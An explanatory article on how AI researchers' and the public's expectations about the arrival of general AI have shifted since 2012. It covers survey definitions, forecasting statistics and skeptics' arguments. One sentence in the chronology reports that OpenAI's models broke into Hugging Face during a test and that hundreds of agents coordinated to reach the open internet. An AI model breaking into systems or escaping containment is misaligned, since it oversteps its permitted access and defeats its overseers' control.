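# Skepticism about the nearness of general AI among researchers and the public since 2012

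## What does it mean to doubt that general AI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, unlike a program built for one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. People have long argued about how soon it will come, and since 2012 their views have been extensively recorded in surveys of AI researchers, forecasting panels, opinion polls, and the dated predictions of well-known optimists and skeptics. Much of this record comes from two projects. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had published at leading AI venues. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a documented record of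 unusually accurate forecasts).

Views on when general AI will arrive range from "it is already here" to "never". Some of this is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "general AI" and so are answering different questions.

### Four doubts

At least four different opinions are called skepticism about general AI. The first is that it will not come soon. The second is that current methods cannot produce it. In the 2020s this mostly means doubt about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and about scaling, the practice of improving them by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power. The third is that no machine could ever have general intelligence. The fourth is that "general intelligence" is not a usable concept, so it makes no sense to debate when it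 will arrive.

Holding one of these opinions rarely commits a person to another. The main exception is that anyone who thinks AGI is impossible must also think that it is not near and that current methods will fail. A person who considers LLMs a dead end may still expect a better method within five years. Someone who believes scaling will lead to AGI may not expect it until 2060, because chips and power stations take time to build.

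Yann LeCun, perhaps the best-known skeptic in the field, holds some of these doubts but not others. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, which underlies LLMs, and left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience there that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence is "complete BS". Yet he thinks the goal is attainable, and said so in a talk that Columbia Engineering reported while he was still at Meta. His company builds "world models", systems meant to predict the consequences of actions, and in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) he hopes they may lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". His claims about timing are rather mild. He put AGI "years away" in a speech covered in Hindustan Times'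 *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, and told the Observer's audience that it would not happen next year. Many people who expect AGI in the 2030s would agree with both remarks.

LeCun also objects to the concept of AGI, commonly defined as AI that can do everything a human can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that humans are not general, so this definition uses a specialized creature as its standard of generality. Instead, the paper proposes a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and that can fill in where people have no skill. In the speech that Hindustan Times covered, LeCun supported this view by arguing that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to understand. They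 do badly at chess, route planning and solving equations compared with computers.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied to LeCun that brains are "extremely general", The Decoder reported. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that an architecture like the brain's could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The two men are partly addressing different questions, since LeCun's evidence concerns what people in fact do well and Hassabis's claim concerns what a brain could learn without practical limits. Neither point implies a date for general AI, but someone who dislikes the word "general" can still say when they expect machines to be able to do every job, and the better surveys ask about that.

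A poll also shows that researchers can doubt current methods without doubting that AGI is near. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Only 3.9% thought AGI could not be built, while 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The last three shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have believed both that AGI is here or close and that it needs a breakthrough. The poll is too small to represent the field.

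How soon a person expects AGI is also separate from whether they like AI. Someone can look forward to AGI and still not expect it until 2100.

### What the surveys ask about

No definition of AGI is generally accepted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review written mostly by language models under human direction, lists eight. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Another definition requires the cognitive range of a well-educated adult across ten domains, so AGI becomes a matter of degree. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. A third definition is based on social change as large as the Industrial Revolution rather than on abilities.

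In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. LEAP's experts give a date around the middle of the century, but the gap doesn't necessarily reflect only a difference in optimism, because AI could meet Alexander's definition years before it met LEAP's.

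The ESPAI surveys avoid the term and ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used that name in 2012 and 2013 for AI able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) wanted to capture the same notion of general AI when they designed the first ESPAI, but they made the test much harder. In their survey and its successors, HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The later questionnaires tell respondents to set aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and add, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents must also assume that science continues without major disruption.

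ESPAI changed Müller and Bostrom's "most professions" to "every task", and "as well as a typical human" to "better and more cheaply". Other things being equal, the older wording should produce earlier dates. The two definitions share a name, which still misleads people. Sarma and colleagues, for example, at one point attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to results that ESPAI obtained with its own.

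Some ESPAI respondents get a different question, about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable once it is possible to build machines that, without help, would do the work better than people and at lower cost. This question too is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone employs them. If an occupation is a set of tasks, HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, yet in every round researchers have predicted that FAOL would arrive many decades after HLMI.

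The instruction about feasibility guards against confusing the date a capability first exists, perhaps in one company's laboratory, with the date it changes how most people work. The second may come much later, and forecasters often differ in which one they mean. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. Alexander separates the two dates in his own forecast. He gives an even chance that fewer than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

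### Even chances and whole curves

Forecasters usually give probabilities for when AGI will arrive rather than naming a single year. The usual summary is the *50% year*, the year by which a person or group thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A 50% year of 2047 means an even chance that AGI arrives after 2047 or never.

A single forecast date does not show how likely general AI is to arrive earlier. Two people could both give 2047 as the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving, even if one is nearly certain that nothing will happen before 2040 and the other sees a 10% chance within four years. They should disagree about almost every practical decision. The combined forecast of the 2023 ESPAI respondents was closer to the second person's view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by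 2047. Müller and Bostrom had asked for the years of 10%, 50% and 90% probability because, as Walsh (2017) explains in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the uncertainty was too large to express with a single date.

ESPAI collects three points from each person. Half of the respondents give the number of years until they would assign probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give probabilities for fixed distances, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. The analysts then fit a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points, so that every respondent has a probability for every future year. Finally they average the curves:

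F(y) = [F₁(y) + F₂(y) + … + Fₙ(y)] / n

Here Fᵢ(y) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year y, and the group's 50% year is the year when F(y) reaches one half. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that other analysts might make different choices in both the fitting and the averaging. The group's 50% year also may not match any respondent's. If one person gives 90% by 2040 and another gives 10%, the pair has a 50% year of 2040, which is neither person's own 50% year.

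It also matters whether a forecast allows for general AI never arriving. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by the median date gives a 40% overall chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but quoting 2050 as the experts' 50% year leaves out the condition.

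### The same people, or new ones

ESPAI is a *repeated cross-section*, meaning that each round uses nearly the same questions with a new sample. The people invited to the 2016 and 2022 rounds had published at the same two machine-learning conferences the year before. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts widened the pool to six venues. If the average answer moves between two rounds, the averages alone don't show whether researchers changed their minds, researchers with other opinions entered the field, or a different kind of person replied.

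A *panel* is a survey repeated with the same people. LEAP used one to track forecasts of how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, the average rose by 0.20 of a level for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of people had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by as much. A cross-sectional comparison would have shown the small net rise but missed most of these individual changes. Panel results can still be skewed, since people drop out and those who stay may not be typical.

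### Dates and years left

Survey reports sometimes give forecasts as a calendar year and sometimes as a distance ("in 45 years"). The distance shrinks as time passes, even if the predicted year stays the same. Someone who said in 2016 that AGI would come in 2061 was looking 45 years ahead. If the same person says 2061 again in 2022, the distance is 39 years.

Something close to this happened in ESPAI. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061, and the 2022 respondents gave it an even chance within 37 years, by 2059. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter. That is correct as a count of years left, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date moved only two years earlier. A later recalculation put the 2022 figure at 2060, which reduces the shift to one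 year.

The change in years left equals the change in the predicted date minus the time that has passed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest ESPAI, gives the years left as 45 in 2016 and 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from time passing, and the other 19 came from the predicted date moving earlier. A forecaster who answers "twenty years" whenever anyone asks is moving the date a year later every year, though the answer may sound consistent.

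The 2016 forecast put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years at 10%. Once those years have passed without HLMI, strictly updating the forecast means removing that 10% and rescaling the remaining probability. The date by which HLMI has an even chance of arriving then moves from 2061 to the year when the original forecast reached 55%, which is somewhat later. Someone who still gives 2061 has therefore moved very slightly toward expecting HLMI sooner. This shift is small compared with the uncertainty in the surveys, so an unchanged calendar year is best read as an unchanged forecast.

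### A short chronology

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning soon became the field's main method. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many kinds of written task from a few examples, and in November 2022 it released the chatbot ChatGPT. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, began to appear in late 2024. The systems of 2026 are agents, which use software tools on their own to carry out long tasks. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company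 Hugging Face during a test. Later accounts, which Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* relays in Greek, described hundreds of agents coordinating to reach the open internet.

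## What did researchers and the public believe around 2012?

Researchers had answered polls about human-level machines long before deep learning began its rise in 2012, but most of these polls were small, and almost every one defined "human-level" differently.

### Polls before 2012

In 1972 Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with "intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results. Nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50, and 25 thought it would take longer than 50. (The column is headed "Percentage", but the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.) The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points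 out that this conflicts with the common belief that early researchers expected success almost at once.

The audience at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006 for the field's fiftieth anniversary, was more skeptical. The organizers asked when, at the earliest, machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose more than 50 years, 50 chose never, and 23 expected it sooner. The audience included many prominent researchers, but also graduate students and a few theoreticians. The wording also set a very demanding standard, since "every other aspect" of intelligence might include a sense of humor, and a machine could do most jobs without one.

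Enthusiasts gave earlier dates. At AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people trying to build general AI, 21 participants gave a 50% chance that a machine could pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test by conversing like a person by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, polled people at its workshop on machine intelligence. The median estimate among the 35 who replied was a 50% chance by 2050, with a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2150.

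People who attend a conference on building general AI have mostly decided already that the project is worth their time, so their optimism is unsurprising, but they may also know the most about it. Alexander Kruel's interviews with 37 people in 2011 and 2012 show the same split. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The median answer was 2031 among AGI researchers and 2062 among other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

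The economist Robin Hanson got a much later date by asking about past progress. Around 2012 he informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half of them said between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, reaching human level would take 200 years in total, and only one of the six who commented on the pace thought it was speeding up. Ten informal answers are weak evidence, and AI Impacts adds that similar questions in the 2016 ESPAI did not, at a glance, imply such long waits. But Hanson's method deserved a larger trial, because experts may know more about their field's past than its future.

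### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Between November 2012 and May 2013, in the months after the ImageNet result, Müller and Bostrom carried out the fullest survey of the period. To avoid putting off skeptics, they left out "artificial general intelligence", "singularity" and other terms that people associated with particular camps. They asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do the work of most professions as well as an ordinary person. They later wished they had said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the year by which HLMI would exist with each of three probabilities. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never".

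The questionnaire went to four quite different groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom did no technical work and many of whom distrusted claims of easy progress;
- people at two conferences on general AI in Oxford in December 2012, most of whom did technical work and wanted the field to return to its original goal;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers;
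- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older and more senior than the average academic.

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| General-AI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
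| All | about 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are group medians. The pooled 50% year is the same as that of the general-AI conference participants, while those of the other three groups are eight to ten years later. The conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses, or 42%, largely because they were more than twice as likely to reply as the most-cited authors. The average of the four medians, which counts each group equally, is 2047. The paper's abstract gives "around 2040-2050", which covers both the pooled year and this average. The table in AI Impacts' list of surveys mistakenly prints the pooled years in the row for the most-cited authors, which makes them look ten years more optimistic than they were.

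The most-cited authors gave 2070 as the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, slightly earlier than the pool's 2075, but with only 29 of them, a five-year gap means little. The groups differed more about what would follow HLMI. The median general-AI participant gave a 90% chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would arrive within 30 years of it, while the median most-cited author gave 50%.

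The 90% years in the table are also too early, because Müller and Bostrom left out respondents who clicked "never". Only seven did so for the 50% year, too few to matter much, but 28 did for the 90% year. If these 28 count as later than any date, the true median is the year by which about 60% of the other answers fall, rather than half. The median of 2075 therefore understates how many researchers were unwilling to be nearly certain.

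Skeptics may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI research since the 1960s, was a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference and refused to take part in the survey. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". To find out whether others had kept quiet for the same reason, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. Two were from the most-cited group and expected HLMI earlier than that group had, while the third gave dates earlier than their own group's mean but later than its median. The paper reports no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies were hardly enough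 to support it or rule it out.

Respondents also chose which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6% and large datasets with 35.5%. Almost a third chose methods that were not yet known. Respondents' choices had no clear relation to the dates they gave for HLMI.

Researchers gave a later date, 2061, in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, but that survey used a harder definition of high-level machine intelligence. The definition may explain the whole difference, so the later date doesn't show that researchers had become more skeptical.

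### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied predictions that people had volunteered rather than given in response to a survey. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and if someone gave a year by which they thought AI was 50% likely, he used that. If a prediction was about AI somewhat weaker or stronger than a human, he used its date unchanged.

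He and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Research on expert judgment suggests that people become good at a task when they repeat it often and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting the first general AI can do either. The predicted dates were indeed scattered, often fifty years apart, but they also seemed to cluster between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) that the paper attributes to experts and 13 of the 33 (39%) that it attributes to non-experts. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

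One explanation for such a cluster is that a date about twenty years off makes current work seem important but can't be refuted during the predictor's current career. Another popular theory held that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions Armstrong and Sotala could test, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later confirmed that predictors' ages barely correlated with how long they expected to wait for AI.

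The paper's most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Katja Grace, who went on to lead the ESPAI surveys, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the probable cause. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts, and someone had read it as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the supposed number of experts. Experts who gave reasons for their dates were therefore counted as non-experts, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*,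 accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the co-authors about how he had coded the data.

The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to the date a person gives. It doesn't show that experts predict better, because very few of the predicted dates had passed. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted the predictors by occupation. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are tiny, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in the last group.

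The clustering partly held up when Armstrong recounted the predictions with the new categories and a wider band, in results published by AI Impacts. Of all the predictions, 36% fell between 10 and 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among AGI researchers and 47% among futurists, but only 27% among other AI researchers, who were nearly as likely to put AI more than 75 years away (23%). Armstrong still saw a preference for the nearer range in every group except the outsiders. The habit of predicting AI in "about twenty years" seems to have belonged mostly to people committed to general AI.

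AI Impacts also cleaned the dataset, removing duplicates, survey results that had been entered as single predictions, and entries that were not about general AI. With a few additions, the cleaned dataset had 65 predictions. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the dates in the surveys were on the order of a decade later. People who volunteer a prediction are more likely to have something exciting to say, which may also explain why early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism that Michie's poll doesn't support. The six public predictions in the dataset from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, while the median computer scientist who answered Michie's 1972 poll said 50 years.

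### What the skeptics wrote

Much of the public argument around 2012 was about the *singularity*, the idea that machines will eventually become more capable than people and then improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, had predicted it for 2045. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves replied to him in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They allowed that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

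Allen and Greaves argued mainly that faster computers are not enough, because someone must also write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three possible sources for that software, which are a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, some way of duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that science had barely begun to understand the brain, and that research would have to accelerate massively to understand it fully by 2045.

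The argument depends on the claim that no other route would get there sooner. Answers to Müller and Bostrom's question about approaches show that many researchers at the time did look to the mind and brain for guidance. Not all of them were as pessimistic about it as Allen. At AI@50, 44 of the 89 people who answered thought that science would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought within 50 years. But copying the brain outright had little support among the field's senior figures. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of the general-AI participants thought that whole-brain emulation might contribute most to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did.

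The exchange soon became bad-tempered. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's book, apparently without having read it. Shermer (2012), the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, mocked the idea of the singularity in *In the Year 9595*, a *Scientific American* column, predicting that it was ten years away "and always will be". In a more technical piece that year, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that deep learning was only a small step toward real intelligence.

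David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, wrote about general AI in the magazine *Aeon* in October 2012, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version. He argued that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. But he also argued that AGI had to be possible, because the laws of physics, as he understood them, allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object in any desired detail, and a brain is a physical object.

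Deutsch blamed the lack of progress toward general AI on bad philosophy. He argued that people are distinctive because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. In his view, researchers who thought of a mind as a machine for turning experiences and rewards into ideas were working on something other than general AI, however impressive their programs became. He did not use this argument to predict when general AI would arrive. He reasoned that because humans have this ability and apes lack it, the relatively few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees must contain what produces it. He therefore thought it plausible that "just a single idea" stood between the field and success, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

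This makes Deutsch hard to place on a scale from early dates to late ones. Armstrong and Sotala, who cite his essay, separate progress that comes from hard work and money from progress that needs a new insight. People can at least roughly predict the dates of large projects, but an insight could come next year or next century. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Someone who agrees with Deutsch therefore has good reason to reject every confident date, including late ones.

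### Did anybody serious expect it?

We don't know whether the general public was more skeptical than researchers around 2012. AI Impacts' list of 20 timeline surveys includes none of the general public from 2010 to 2014, so it doesn't show when ordinary people expected human-level AI. The collection of public predictions includes six outsiders, with a median of 2101, but they are too few to represent the public, and they had chosen to write or speak about the subject.

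Some serious researchers in 2012 did expect general AI within decades, contrary to the common claim that "nobody serious" did. When Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited authors in AI for the year by which general AI would have a 50% chance of existing, at least half of those who gave one said 2050 or earlier, within 37 years. Their median year for a 10% chance was 2024, only eleven years away.

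The claim would fail even if all 71 authors who did not reply would have given a date after 2050. At least 11 of the 100, and probably about 15, would still have given general AI an even chance by 2050, depending on how many of the 29 who replied had clicked "never". Deutsch's complaint that AI was "one of the most self-confident fields" in announcing that success was close also counts against the claim, because he evidently met that opinion often.

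The claim is closer to the truth if "within decades" means within one or two decades. Müller and Bostrom describe the researchers who pursued general AI directly as a small minority, and even at the general-AI conferences, the median participant did not give general AI an even chance of arriving before 2040. At AI@50, only nine of 123 respondents thought that machines could simulate all of human intelligence within 25 years, by 2031.

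## How have researchers' expected dates moved since 2016?

Researchers gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2060 in surveys from 2016 to 2022, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in 2024. These dates are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and come from ESPAI, which AI Impacts describes as the largest and longest-running survey of its kind. The same survey's dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) were 2098 or later in every round.

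### The four rounds

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it invited only a random half of these researchers, because another survey was using the other half's addresses. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

| Round | Answers collected | Venues | Replies | Response rate | HLMI 10% year | HLMI 50% year | FAOL 50% year |
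|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | mid-2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 5 to 24, 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% | – | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 and 2023 figures are from Grace and colleagues, whose paper covers both rounds, and the 2024 figures are from Portfolio.hu.

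Some sources, including AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, give 2059 for the 2022 round. That early summary and the later paper both put the 50% point 37 years away, and neither explains why their dates differ. The difference may be only rounding, since 37 and a half years from July 2022 is January 2060.

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitations described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", although they linked to earlier rounds. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so AI Impacts then offered the money to everyone. Each person saw only part of the questionnaire, so fewer people answered any one question than the totals suggest. The 2023 date for HLMI is based on 1,714 answers and the date for FAOL on 774.

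The analysts included respondents who thought HLMI would never come, whereas Müller and Bostrom left such respondents out of their medians. In 2022 the analysts counted "never" as the longest wait anyone else had given, and in 2023 as 100 million years. The exact number made no difference to the 2023 results.

AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. Until then, 2047 remained the standard figure. Sarma and colleagues still cited it in April 2026, although the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given 2042. AI Impacts reduced the sample from 2,052 to 1,580 by removing people it had invited by mistake. On its website, it describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round was larger.

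### When the date moved

The year by which researchers expected a 50% chance of HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. It moved by one year in the six years to the 2022 survey, thirteen in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and five in the fourteen months after that. About two-thirds of the change (68%) came in the second of these periods. If the 2022 figure is 2059, the shifts are two, twelve and five years, which makes little difference.

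Before 2022, researchers' expected date moved earlier by about two months a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, it moved earlier by about eleven years per year. The shift slowed to about four years per year between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, still far faster than before ChatGPT.

The 13-year shift is too large to explain by chance differences between samples. Grace and colleagues compared the two surveys using Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers, and got a p-value of 0.0001. If the two groups of researchers had held the same views, a difference at least this large would have appeared about once in 10,000 surveys. The test used only the half of respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities. The shift could also reflect a change in the kind of person who replied rather than a change of mind.

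The 10% year moved from 2025 in the 2016 round to 2029 in the 2022 round, then back to 2027 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became slightly more doubtful about a very early arrival, even as their 50% year moved a little earlier. The 2016 respondents' 10% year has passed without HLMI, which is consistent with their forecast because they had given that outcome a 90% chance.

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year moved 13 years earlier, while the 10% year, which was already close and had little room to move, came two years earlier. Measured as waits, the two fell by roughly the same proportion. The wait for a 10% chance fell from seven years to four, a drop of 43%, and the wait for a 50% chance fell from about 38 years to 24, a drop of 37%.

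The 10% year also doesn't show how many researchers took an early arrival seriously. It is the year by which the researchers' average probability reaches 10%. The average would reach 10% in 2027 if every researcher gave a 10% chance by then, but also if one in ten was certain and the rest gave no chance.

### Other ways of asking in the same survey

ESPAI's two ways of collecting forecasts produce very different dates. In 2023, respondents who supplied years gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, by 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put that point 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two answers, and the 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year change since 2022. The gap can't have caused that change, since AI Impacts split respondents evenly between the two methods in both rounds. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined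 2022 forecast of 37 years.

AI Impacts also used the 2023 ESPAI to try Robin Hanson's method, which infers the wait from past progress, on a larger group. It asked researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they began working in it. Someone who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would, at a steady pace, expect to wait another 20. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the century or more implied by the answers Hanson had gathered informally. The calculation assumes that progress doesn't speed up, but 60% of respondents said it had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 17% said the first half.

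Researchers in 2016 were more likely than those in 2023 to say that their field was speeding up (67% said so), but they expected HLMI 14 years later than the 2023 respondents did.

The dates for full automation of labor have been much less stable. They moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023 and another 18 years earlier by 2024. The net change since 2016 is 38 years earlier, twice as large as the change for HLMI. The gap between the HLMI and full automation dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Nobody has established why the gap is so large, though the wording and order of the questions may contribute. Measured by their full automation dates, researchers have become less skeptical since 2022, but in 2024 the year by which they gave it a 50% chance was still 74 years away. In 2023 they also gave a 10% chance of full automation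 by 2037.

In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues report both averaged curves and median answers for FAOL. The averaged curves put an even chance of full automation in 2136, while the median answer was 100 years, or 2116. The averaged curves from 2023 also give 2116, so comparing them with the 2016 median would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

Forecasts for narrower achievements do not show a steady decline in skepticism since 2016 either. Of the 18 individual tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for automating AI researchers moved earlier.

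### Other surveys from 2016 to 2019

Four other surveys cover the years between the first two ESPAI rounds. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled the senior researchers honored as Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He asked when we would achieve superintelligence, using Nick Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

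Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and co-author of the first ESPAI paper, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing but drawn a conclusion about danger. People can worry about something they expect in 40 years, and Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll.

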